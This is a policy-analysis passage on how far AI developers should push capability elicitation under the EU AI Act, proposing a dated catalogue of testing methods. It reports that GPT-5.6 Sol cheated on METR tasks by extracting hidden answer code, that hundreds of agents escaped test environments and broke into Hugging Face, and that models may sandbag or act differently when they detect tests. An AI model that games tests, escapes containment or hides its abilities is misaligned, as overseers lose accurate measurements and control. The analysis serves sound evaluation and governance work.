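The contrast may arise because a harness matters most when it lacks something the model needs. ARC Prize's standard harness left Astra to rely on its own notes, whereas the programming harnesses were already adequate and further refinement added little. If so, checking a harness for missing essentials is more useful than looking for the best brand.

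### How to count a cheated task

Testers can also change a result after the runs are over. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

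METR then calculated the time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways, from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the suite can measure reliably |

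The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, harness and budget were the same. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

Each rule for scoring runs that ended in cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had kept trying. Excluding them removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes measures the model's ability to exploit flaws in the test. That may interest an evaluator worried about security, but it is different from the ability to do the software task.

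METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A prompt that pushes a model hard to succeed might therefore raise its score while making the score less trustworthy. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

Scoring errors can also make a model look less capable than it is. When METR compared the programming harnesses, its scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. Such corrections are necessary, but METR had warned in its earlier guide that testers who wrongly excuse failures will overestimate the model's capability.

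### Which gains are solid enough to write down

An elicitation method is worth recording as a technique if its gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs, appears with more than one model, and has been found by another team. Raising the budget until the score stops rising comes closest to meeting these criteria. AISI and Irregular found that larger budgets raised scores on separate sets of hacking tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues found the same on mathematics and expert questions.

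Under a best available techniques clause, the technique would be a testing procedure rather than a fixed number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flattening when the score grows by less than one point for each tenfold increase in the token budget. By that measure, all ten models were still improving on AISI's hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. A tester who runs out of money at that point should report that the curve was still rising, so that nobody mistakes the last score for the model's maximum. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" and on ways to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones, but neither is ready to replace the long runs.

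Keeping a model's earlier reasoning and summarising long histories produced the largest gains of all in ARC Prize's test, 36 to about 80 points depending on the reasoning effort, and a gain of 25 points in OpenAI's. The entry would have to say that the evidence comes from one company's models on one suite. AISI's budget experiments do not extend this evidence, because every run used summaries and there was no comparison without them.

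Repeated attempts also pass, with conditions. They helped on every suite that McFadyen and colleagues tried, but the gain from splitting a budget into ten runs ranged from 3 to 28 points and was smaller for newer models. An entry would need to state a date, the kind of task and how a user would recognise the right answer.

Replacing one competent programming harness with another does not qualify as a best available technique on present evidence, because most of the differences in pass rates were too small to distinguish from chance. Particular prompts are hard to prescribe because AISI treats prompt design as a craft, and wording that works for one model may not help with its successor.

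A tester can already say that fine-tuning belongs on the list of elicitation techniques, but not how much it should add to a measured capability. Davidson and colleagues found large gains at low cost, and an attacker who can train a copy of a model would have good reason to try it. But the Davidson figures come from other researchers' papers on models that are now several generations old, and the 2026 experiments by AISI, METR and ARC Prize varied budgets, attempts and harnesses but did not train the models further.

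## AI testing duties that already refer to the state of the art

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them with up-to-date elicitation methods, and a voluntary code describes how a company can meet this duty. The two documents give a few examples of elicitation methods but don't specify how much of any method is enough.

### From the AI Act to an appendix

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers are the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market. Systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale danger to the public that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models. The experts who drafted the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI assumed that the duty would apply to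 only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

Article 55 names no protocol or edition, so its reference is dynamic. But its two requirements, "standardised" and "state of the art", are hard to meet together. A protocol becomes standard only after many testers have adopted it, and by then somebody has usually found a better method. A company using a common two-year-old protocol could claim to meet the first requirement, and a company using a harness it finished last month could claim to meet the second.

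A provider can show compliance with the Act through a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until there is one, the provider can rely on an approved code of practice. A provider that uses neither has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. No harmonised standard appears to cover Article 55 yet, so most of the detail comes from the code.

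Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and other interested groups. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) dates the code's publication to 10 July 2025 and lists its signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers elicitation. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 55 still applies to any model of theirs that meets the definition and is on the EU market.

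Signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty, but the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Technical guidelines had a similar status in the Pulp Mills case.

### Definitions that leave out cost and proven use

The glossary in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time". It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

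| Term | How advanced the method must be | Proven use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAT under OSPAR | Latest stage of development | Practical suitability, for which a recent successful trial counts | Economic feasibility counts |
| BAT under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive | Most effective and advanced stage | Developed to a scale the industry could use | Viable for the industry |
| Best practice in the AI code | Whatever providers accept as best at the time | Acceptance by providers | Not mentioned |
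| State of the art in the AI code | The forefront, beyond best practice | Not required | Not mentioned |

In the AI code, "state of the art" includes research, which it does not under OSPAR. The term is therefore closer to the strictest of the three German grades than to the middle one, even though the middle grade is also called "state of the art."

The AI code has no proven-use test, which matters for methods such as keeping a model's earlier reasoning between moves. The evidence for that method comes from only one company's models on one suite of puzzle games, so a pollution document would probably class it as an emerging technique. Under the AI code, a developer might have to use it as soon as the results came out. This avoids the delay under the Industrial Emissions Directive, where a better dust filter can wait twelve years or more. But researchers publish new elicitation methods constantly,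 and two competent experts could disagree about which are at the forefront. A proven-use test would screen out methods that work only on the model their inventors tried.

The chapter's recitals, which explain its principles, address cost by requiring the degree of scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk and allowing simpler ways of complying for small companies. They also permit a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This exception is narrow for elicitation, because a weak test may miss a capability that a stronger one would reveal.

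Best practice must be "accepted amongst providers", which also gives the companies that bear the duty some control over the standard. If none of them fine-tuned their models before testing, fine-tuning would not be best practice, however well it worked. A regulator could still argue that it was state of the art, but would have to rely on research rather than on what other companies do. In the EU's industrial system, governments, suppliers and environmental groups also have a say in what counts as best.

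### What the appendix on elicitation requires

The glossary defines model elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" what a model does in tests, so that testers can accurately measure the full range of abilities it can probably reach. Appendix 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out what the model can do and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by performing badly on purpose.

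The appendix's examples are adjusting the computing power available during the test, rate limits, scaffolding (another word for a harness) and tools, along with fine-tuning and prompt engineering. These cover most of the methods that testers have measured. The examples leave out repeated attempts, although a developer could count them as extra computing power.

Suppose a developer is worried that its new model could help criminals break into a hospital's network. The appendix sets two minimum requirements for the tests:

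1. The developer must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in that scenario.
2. It must also match the way it expects customers to use the model. If they will run it in a coding product that supplies tools, a test without those tools is not enough.

The rule about criminals is more useful because a developer can breach it regardless of the state of the art. A hacking run with a 50-million-token limit costs about $10 on average, which a gang could easily afford, so a developer that stopped every run at one million tokens would clearly breach the rule.

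The difficulty is that the developer also writes the scenario, and different scenarios call for very different tests. It could imagine a few amateurs with an ordinary subscription, or a gang that includes a machine-learning engineer who can fine-tune a copy of the model. The chapter's rules on protecting models from theft are more exact, defining one class of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The chapter has no such profile for the people whose elicitation abilities the developer must match.

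Other parts of the chapter support the elicitation duty. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineers to fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Where appropriate, they must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for an evaluation. This is one of the few numbers in the rules on testing, and it measures the testers' time, not the strength of the elicitation.

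Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can skip outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for abilities the tests may have missed.

The company then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report must describe how the company elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also keep a record of why it chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. In this respect the AI code is stricter than the Stockholm Convention.

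These requirements apply in full when a company carries out a full risk assessment, which it must do at least once before release. The lighter tests it can use during development do not have to meet the appendix's requirements.

### How the Commission can check

The Article 55 duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. It can request documents, obtain access to a model, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

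The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission may request access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and up to every level of access the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot see how officials are testing. It may appoint outside experts after checking their ties with the company over at least the previous 12 months.

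With the weights, the Commission's testers could fine-tune the model themselves and compare their score with the company's. If the company reported that its model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks and the Commission's testers got 60%, something was probably missing from the company's tests. But a higher score obtained later would not prove a breach. The Commission would still have to show that the missing technique was state of the art when the company ran its tests, or that the relevant criminals could have used it. The regulation's chapter on evaluations does not help with this, because it covers access and experts but specifies no elicitation method.

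So far the European Commission has relied on discussion. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical dialogues with companies as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue about a company's internal testing before requesting access to a model. Staff numbers are another reason to start with talks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people.

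The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for the providers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered the companies' use of outside experts to test their models, and that her staff were analysing the replies (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. In one case, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

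That case also raised the question of when the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

The incident also shows that thorough elicitation is risky as well as expensive. A test with hacking tools, a large budget and few safeguards measures a model's abilities better, but the model can do more damage if it escapes. The EU considers side effects when it decides what is BAT, but the AI code's definition of elicitation does not mention them. The chapter deals with containment separately, by requiring isolated environments for models.

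### American laws and companies' own rules

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how it takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not specify how thoroughly developers must try to elicit a model's capabilities. New York's RAISE Act builds on the Californian approach. Developers write much of the content of their own duties, as countries do with their national pledges under the Paris Agreement, so a developer that promises little may find it easy to comply.

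In its 2025 framework, OpenAI aimed to estimate the full capability that an adversary could get out of a model using the best scaffolding available at the time. This is close to a best available techniques clause, but OpenAI both chose the wording and judged whether it had met the standard.

Companies are hard to compare on this point from what they publish. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, compared the code's appendix with the testing that eight developers had reported. Four of the eight are not on the Commission's list of signatories. One entry notes that a company used flexible token limits in hacking tests and reported results on weapons-related tasks that count a success if any of five attempts works. An entry like this can show that a company used a method, but without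 a reference for what the method usually achieves, readers can't tell whether five attempts were more than enough or far too few.

### The documents closest to a catalogue

Several organisations publish advice that a tester could use to interpret "state of the art". METR's 2024 guidelines were an early attempt. METR's later *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows how an imaginary developer might write the framework that the code requires. METR warns that the example does not represent its view of an ideal framework and that nobody has reviewed it for legal compliance. A later version, METR (2025), requires "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques", which repeats the phrase in the appendix that a developer would be trying to interpret.

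The AI Security Institute's protocol is more practical. It treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms", which a working group inside the institute coordinates. It also describes how testers can model different attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, which is what testers need to follow the code's rule on matching criminals. But the institute is British, so it has no formal role in interpreting EU law.

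The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, has issued voluntary draft guidance on managing misuse risks and on running automated tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published short papers on good testing practice since 2024. These papers may carry more legal weight than the Forum intended, because the code defines best practice as what providers accept. A recommendation that all the Forum's members endorsed would be strong evidence of acceptance.

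| Document | Date of version | Ranks methods or gives typical gains? | Does a law point to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2 of the EU code | July 2025 | No, it gives examples | Indirectly, through the AI Act's rules on codes |
| METR's guidelines | 2024, version 0.1 | No | No |
| METR's sample framework | November 2025 | No | No, it follows the code |
| AI Security Institute's protocol | 2025 | No, it gives a procedure | No |
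| Draft guidance from the US Center | 2025 and 2026 | No | Not for elicitation |
| Frontier Model Forum papers | From 2024 | No | No, but they may be evidence of best practice |

The code mentions the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models. When developers list possible risks, they must take into account information from initiatives such as the Network, if the AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for that purpose. The Network has no similar role in elicitation, although its members have run joint tests to make their results more comparable.

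European standards could eventually replace the code as the main way to show compliance. But the Commission's original request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC concerned high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, not the models that Article 55 covers.

Together these documents contain much of what a benchmark would need. The code provides the legal link and examples, the AI Security Institute has a procedure, and researchers have measured some of the gains. Nobody is responsible for compiling the evidence, so no official document records how much a given method raised scores on particular models at a particular date. The nearest legal equivalent to a BAT-AEL would be a key performance indicator, which the EU AI Act's *Article 56* allows codes to include "as appropriate". The safety chapter sets none for elicitation.

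It is also unclear who must revise the guidance and when. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code "as appropriate", especially as new standards emerge, but sets no date. Dastra, which sells compliance software, expects a review at least every two years. The drafters wanted faster updates, and in their statement they called on the AI Office to add guidance continually, in light of new developments. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. It could discuss what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation, but its members are signatories, so it excludes outside testers and critics, who have seats in the Seville process.

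### Whether vague wording is safer than a list

The drafters had reasons to avoid a detailed list. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was meant to be "future-proof" and to suit models that did not yet exist. Elicitation advice goes out of date quickly, as the case of the ten short runs showed, so a company that followed an old list could obey the rule and still test badly.

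A list can also make testing less thorough. A developer may know that its model responds unusually well to a method nobody else has tried. Under the general duty it has to consider that method, but with a list it may try only the listed methods. Lawyers would probably encourage this, since a completed checklist is easy to defend. A public list of the methods that best bring out hacking or weapons skills might also help criminals, although many of these methods are already published.

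These are good objections to a closed list that replaces the general duty, but they are weaker against a list that serves as a minimum. The same chapter of the code already contains a minimum list. Appendix 4 lists specific measures for protecting models from theft, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of at least 256 bits. A company may depart from certain measures if it achieves the same objective in another way and justifies this in its report. The code also names a RAND study on securing model weights as an example of guidance that companies can compare their security against. The drafters therefore did not think that naming techniques would inevitably make a rule obsolete. Elicitation changes faster than encryption, which is a reason to revise a list of elicitation techniques more often, though it may also be why the drafters did not write one.

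Vague wording also makes a code harder to enforce, which is easy to overlook when the code is new and everyone is cooperating. If the Commission tried to fine a company for weak elicitation, the company could reply that experts disagreed about the forefront of research at the time. The Commission would have to reconstruct the state of the art for a particular month, using papers that tested other models with other harnesses. Argentina failed to prove its case against the mill even with a document that both sides accepted. A fine of several hundred million euros would almost certainly end up in court, and a cautious regulator might decide not to impose it.

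The vagueness also hurts companies that want to comply, because they cannot find out in advance whether testing with 50 million tokens and no fine-tuning will satisfy the AI Office. A careless developer, meanwhile, can describe almost any serious-looking effort as state of the art. The duty to record reasons helps against a company that never considered fine-tuning, which will have nothing on file, but it is less useful against one that considered fine-tuning, rejected it as too expensive and wrote that down.

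## Whether a maintained elicitation catalogue could serve the same function

Article 55 is too vague to give developers and the European Commission a shared reference. If the analogy with pollution control holds, an elicitation catalogue might provide one, as the BAT conclusions do for a brickworks and its permit authority.

Nobody appears to have proposed a law that points to such a catalogue, although several organisations have come close. AISI called for common tools, shared norms and places where testers can responsibly exchange results. The nearest existing document is *Best Practice*, published on 24 July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network consists of nine countries and the EU, and until recently was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Best Practice* has a detailed section on elicitation that does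 not rank methods or give typical gains. The guidance also leaves out tests of agents (models that work through long tasks with tools), where harnesses and budgets matter most.

The opposition is indirect too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described its account of testing practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as a snapshot, and added that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". A company that takes this view would resist a list that ranks some methods above others.

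### The analogy in six premises

The EU's reference documents influence permits because certain things are true of industrial plants. A catalogue could work in a similar way if the corresponding things are true of AI tests:

1. Testers can rank elicitation methods by measured results.
2. Somebody can find out what the best testers achieve.
3. Editors can revise the list as fast as it goes out of date.
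4. "Available" has a workable meaning even though budgets differ widely.
5. The editors can be both expert and independent.
6. Publishing the list does not help criminals or spoil the tests.

### Ranking methods without a smokestack

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) argues for regulating computing power because it is a physical quantity, like the carbon emitted from a smokestack, while judging a model's capabilities is subjective. The contrast is fair, because if a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks with one harness and 60% with another, testers have no instrument to determine whether its real ability is 60% or 90%.

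Ranking the two harnesses requires much less. If the model, tasks and grading are the same, and nobody cheated, the second harness brought out more of the model's capability. Under the network's guidance, grading should likewise always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do.

False gains are a harder problem. A model that exploits a flaw in the test raises its score without showing the skill, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores can also rise by luck, since a team that tries fifty prompts on the same hundred tasks will probably find one that does well only on those tasks. The guidance suggests dividing the tasks into three separate groups, with two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning the method, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It describes looking at the last group during tuning as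 one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. A catalogue's editors could refuse any evidence from tasks the testers had already tuned on.

Rankings of elicitation methods also carry over to new cases less reliably than rankings of pollution controls. A dust filter that works at one brickworks will probably work at another that uses similar clay, but elicitation advice can fail on the next model, as the case of the ten short runs showed. A catalogue entry can therefore establish only that one method beat another on named models by a certain date. That is enough for a legal minimum, but not to show that a developer who used the better method found all of the model's capabilities.

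### What developers keep to themselves

The Seville office learns what a good kiln achieves by sending out questionnaires, but AI developers volunteer less information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. All three were weak on listing the conditions the developer had used to elicit the model's abilities.

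Companies' safety policies do not fill the gap. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that seven of twelve published policies covered elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy that names prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools for offering no evidence that these match what an attacker would do.

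Better reporting would help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological risks, and is labelled "version 1" because updates are expected. The large developers also have an information-sharing agreement, announced by the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025, but its February 2026 progress update concerns threats and vulnerabilities rather than test methods.

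Still, the editors of a catalogue would depend less on industry than the Seville office does. Measuring a brickworks' dust requires access to the site, but anyone can pay to use a released model. ARC Prize and McFadyen et al. ran their own experiments and did not need questionnaires. The main exception is fine-tuning, which usually requires the developer's help unless the model's weights are public.

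Developers also have a commercial reason to publish some methods. High scores attract customers, so OpenAI explained publicly how it had raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. A paper mill has no similar reason to publish how it cuts pollution. But a high score on a weapons test brings restrictions, so AI developers have little to gain from publishing the methods that raise those scores. A catalogue would probably have good evidence on general methods, such as larger budgets, and poor evidence on methods specific to dangerous subjects.

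### Twelve doublings in four years

The growth of time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that models can complete, gives a rough idea of how fast a catalogue would go out of date. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that time horizons for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models released after February exceeded both trends. For software tasks, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a doubling "roughly every four months".

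At that rate, a yearly edition would span three doublings, an eightfold change. The EU allows up to four years for exchanging information on one reference document, which would span twelve doublings, a change of about 4,100 times. The table shows how much the result depends on the estimate.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
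| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | about 1,190 times |
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |

On the fastest estimate, models that can do an hour's work today would be followed in four years by models that can do about two years of one person's full-time work. The trend isn't reliable that far ahead, and Anthropic accepts that the curve may flatten, though it has seen no sign of this yet. Even the slowest estimate rules out a timetable like Seville's.

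As tasks get longer, the numbers in an entry go out of date faster than the procedures. The AI Security Institute keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, but even with that limit the two strongest models it tested succeeded on nearly all of its six longest tasks. The advice to raise the budget until the score levels off, by contrast, was good two years ago and still is. An entry should therefore describe a procedure and attach dated numbers to it.

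A whole approach can also go out of date. Caputo (2025) describes AI rules based on the assumption that developers improve their models mainly through ever larger initial training runs, which regulators can track by following computing resources. He sees increasing evidence that this pattern is ending. A catalogue could rest on a similar unnoticed assumption, such as that models do not hold back during tests. An expiry date does not prevent this, but it makes someone review the entry.

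New measurements are cheap enough to repeat often. If the editors tested three models on 100 tasks, ten times each, under six set-ups, they would need 18,000 runs. AISI's long hacking runs cost $10 each on average, and at that price the total would be $180,000. Reviewing one EU reference document costs an estimated €7 million. Newer models may cost more to run, and the editors would have to pay staff, but the difference is large.

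Reaching agreement takes longer than taking measurements. Members of the network met in San Diego in December 2025 to identify good practice in automated testing and reached a preliminary consensus. Their guidance took another seven months to appear, in July 2026, even though it contains no performance figures to dispute. Ten governments negotiating every number could hardly produce a yearly edition. The editors would therefore need the power to update an entry themselves, as long as governments could strike it out afterwards. This would make the delegation easy to revoke, as Dorf's test requires.

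### What is "available" when budgets differ

A developer tests an AI model to find out what other people could do with it on their own budgets, so whether the industry can afford a test method is only one consideration.

Those other people may collectively spend more than any tester. *Safety standards*, a forum post, points out that a whole industry would try to bring out a new model's abilities in biotechnology, and that neither the developer nor an auditor could match that effort. The post suggests forecasting instead. If companies' biotech products show what GPT-4 and GPT-5 could do, extending the trend gives an estimate for GPT-6 before its release. METR has outlined research on a related idea, adding a "safety margin" to test results to account for improvements discovered later. A catalogue could list a recommended margin alongside its methods.

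For the tests, a catalogue entry could state what each method costs, and the law could set who must pay. A method would count as available if a realistic attacker could afford it, or if a typical developer of models with the risk in question could. A hacking run that costs at most $60 would meet both conditions. A small gang could not afford a $2 million fine-tuning project, but a company that spent $500 million on training could, so the project would meet the second condition.

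This works for large developers, but it leaves a gap for smaller ones and independent testers that the network's guidance does not close. It remains, in the network's words, an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and what a tester short of money should do first.

### Who could edit it

Some of the best-qualified people have left developers. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the AI Security Institute employs former OpenAI and Google employees. So a public body can attract the expertise, though it will have to check its staff's remaining ties to their old employers, and some of them may want to go back.

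An industry body would be the easiest editor to set up, but it would also be the hardest to trust. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices drew on interviews and workshops with experts from its member companies, and it acknowledged that researchers had little scientific consensus to work from. If the Forum ran the catalogue alone, its members would be setting the standards for testing their own models, as if brickmakers' associations wrote the BAT conclusions for their industry.

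The international network is more independent of the companies but less independent of governments. After the San Diego meeting, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, promised that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, is not a member. Since its launch in November 2024, the network has also changed its name and moved its focus from safety to measurement, which suggests that a catalogue it maintained could change direction with its members' politics.

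A workable arrangement might copy the division of labour in Seville. A small permanent office would run the experiments and write the entries. Developers, independent testers and academics would submit results and comment under their own names, and anyone who disagreed could have a split view recorded. A regulator would then decide whether to give each entry legal effect. The office would need its own computing budget, because developers could influence what it measured if it depended on them for free access.

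### Whether publication helps the wrong people

A ranked list would save a criminal some time, even though most of its contents would already be public. The methods most useful to a criminal get around a model's safeguards. The Star describes testers in London who asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon and used a custom algorithm when it refused. Developers can switch the safeguards off to measure capability, so the catalogue could leave these methods out. Fine-tuning data that teaches a model about weapons would still be too sensitive to publish.

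A test stops being reliable when its questions leak into a model's training data, because the model can then remember the answers. Publishing a method does not cause this, just as telling learner drivers which manoeuvres an examiner may ask for does not tell them the route. NIST has begun to apply the same idea in a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

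A standard harness also carries a risk that the driving test does not. If every developer used the same one, descriptions of it would end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to recognise it. The network's guidance warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and may recognise a test without mentioning it. An entry should therefore describe what a harness has to do, such as preserving the model's earlier reasoning, and leave the exact wording to each tester.

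### A sample entry

The findings in the illustrative entry below come from the experiments by AISI, Irregular, and McFadyen and colleagues, but the format and the two dates at the end are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Method | Raise the token budget in steps until the score levels off |
| Evidence | Hacking tasks (AISI and Irregular); mathematics, expert questions, software and medical conversations (McFadyen and colleagues) |
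| Conditions | Most useful on long tasks; take the final score from tasks not used for tuning; report runs with cheating separately |
| When to stop | When a tenfold increase in tokens adds less than one point; if the money runs out first, report that the score was still rising |
| Expected gain | About 8 points on hacking tasks (10 million to 50 million tokens); about 12 points on mathematics (1 million to 10 million) and expert questions (64,000 to 5 million); about 1 point or less on software tasks with budgets that were already large |
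| Cost | On hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, about $10 a run on average and less than $60 |
| Models tested | OpenAI and Anthropic models released up to March 2026, among others |
| Published | 1 January 2027 |
| Expires | 1 July 2027 |

The expected gain looks like a BAT-AEL, but a regulator could not enforce it like one, because a model that gains nothing from a larger budget may have reached its limit. The regulator would instead use the figure to identify results that need checking. If a developer reported no gain on hacking tasks where other models gained eight points, the regulator would have a reason to ask whether the harness had cut runs off early.

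Six months is a short life for a technical document, but task length almost triples in that time if it doubles every four months. The evidence in this entry was already nine months behind the newest models on the day of publication.

### A short clause

The clause below is also an illustration. It joins parts of the regimes that have already been tried to the sample entry's expiry date.

1. Before releasing a model, a provider shall test it with methods at least as effective as those in the catalogue. It shall also use any more effective method that it knows of or could reasonably have found.
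2. A provider may replace a listed method if it records, before release, results showing that its own method brings out at least as much, or evidence that the listed method does not work on its model. Cost is a sufficient reason only if the provider also shows that its model is less capable than one that has already passed full testing.
3. After its expiry date an entry remains a minimum, but following it no longer counts as evidence that the provider did enough.
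4. The editors shall keep in a confidential annex any detail that would substantially help criminals or reveal test questions. Providers and approved testers may read the annex once they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The floor in paragraph 1, with its duty to go further, resembles OSPAR's rule on additional measures. Paragraph 2 combines the Industrial Emissions Directive's rules on unlisted techniques and on derogations. Paragraph 3 applies the EU's deadline for reassessing derogations to the technical document itself. The annex follows the Seville rules on confidential plant data.

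One weakness is the phrase "could reasonably have found", which brings back some of the vagueness the catalogue was meant to remove. A closed list would be clearer, but a developer could try only the techniques on it. With the clause, the catalogue would still set a dated minimum, and only the extra effort would be open to dispute.

### A developer follows an expired entry

Suppose the catalogue has an entry on repeated attempts, which recommends splitting the budget for mathematics problems into ten short runs. The entry expired in July. In September a developer follows it exactly with a new model, which solves 40% of the problems. One long run with the same total budget would have solved 55%.

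The developer has met the minimum as written, but paragraph 3 removes the protection this would otherwise give. The question is whether it could reasonably have found the better method. For a modest sum, it could have rerun 40 of the problems with both short and long runs. If the model had solved 16 with short runs and 22 with long ones, the difference might be partly luck, but it would be a good reason to check the rest. A developer can try another method much faster than a mill owner can try another filter, so it has less excuse for relying on an old edition.

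The developer might reply that the editors were at fault for not revising the entry. That is a reasonable point if the entry expired last week, and a regulator could allow a short grace period. But the developer could see the expiry date from the start. If the office lost its funding and every entry lapsed, developers would be left with a general duty and an old list of minimum methods, which is slightly more than they have now.

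### A developer has a better private method

Suppose a developer finds a way of fine-tuning its models that adds 20 points on hacking tasks, and uses it to build a security product. The developer then tests its next model for dangerous capabilities using only the listed methods. This clearly breaches paragraph 1, because the developer knew of a better method. A regulator might find evidence of that knowledge in the company's advertising.

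It is harder to decide whether the developer must share the method. If it reports the method and the editors add it to the catalogue, every rival benefits from its research, so the developer would be tempted to say as little as possible. BAT rules create the same problem for a mill that pilots a better filter.

The editors could publish the score gain and keep the method in the annex for a year, or share it only with the regulator. Other developers would then know that fine-tuning can add 20 points on such tasks and that their own tests may understate what their models can do. EU permits similarly set a limit without prescribing the equipment. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that adds 20 points to one company's model may add five to another's.

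A strict duty might also discourage companies from looking for better methods. This risk seems smaller than for a paper mill, because elicitation research also makes products more useful. The risk is greatest in subjects such as biological weapons, where a company has nothing to sell.

### A small provider cannot afford the listed budget

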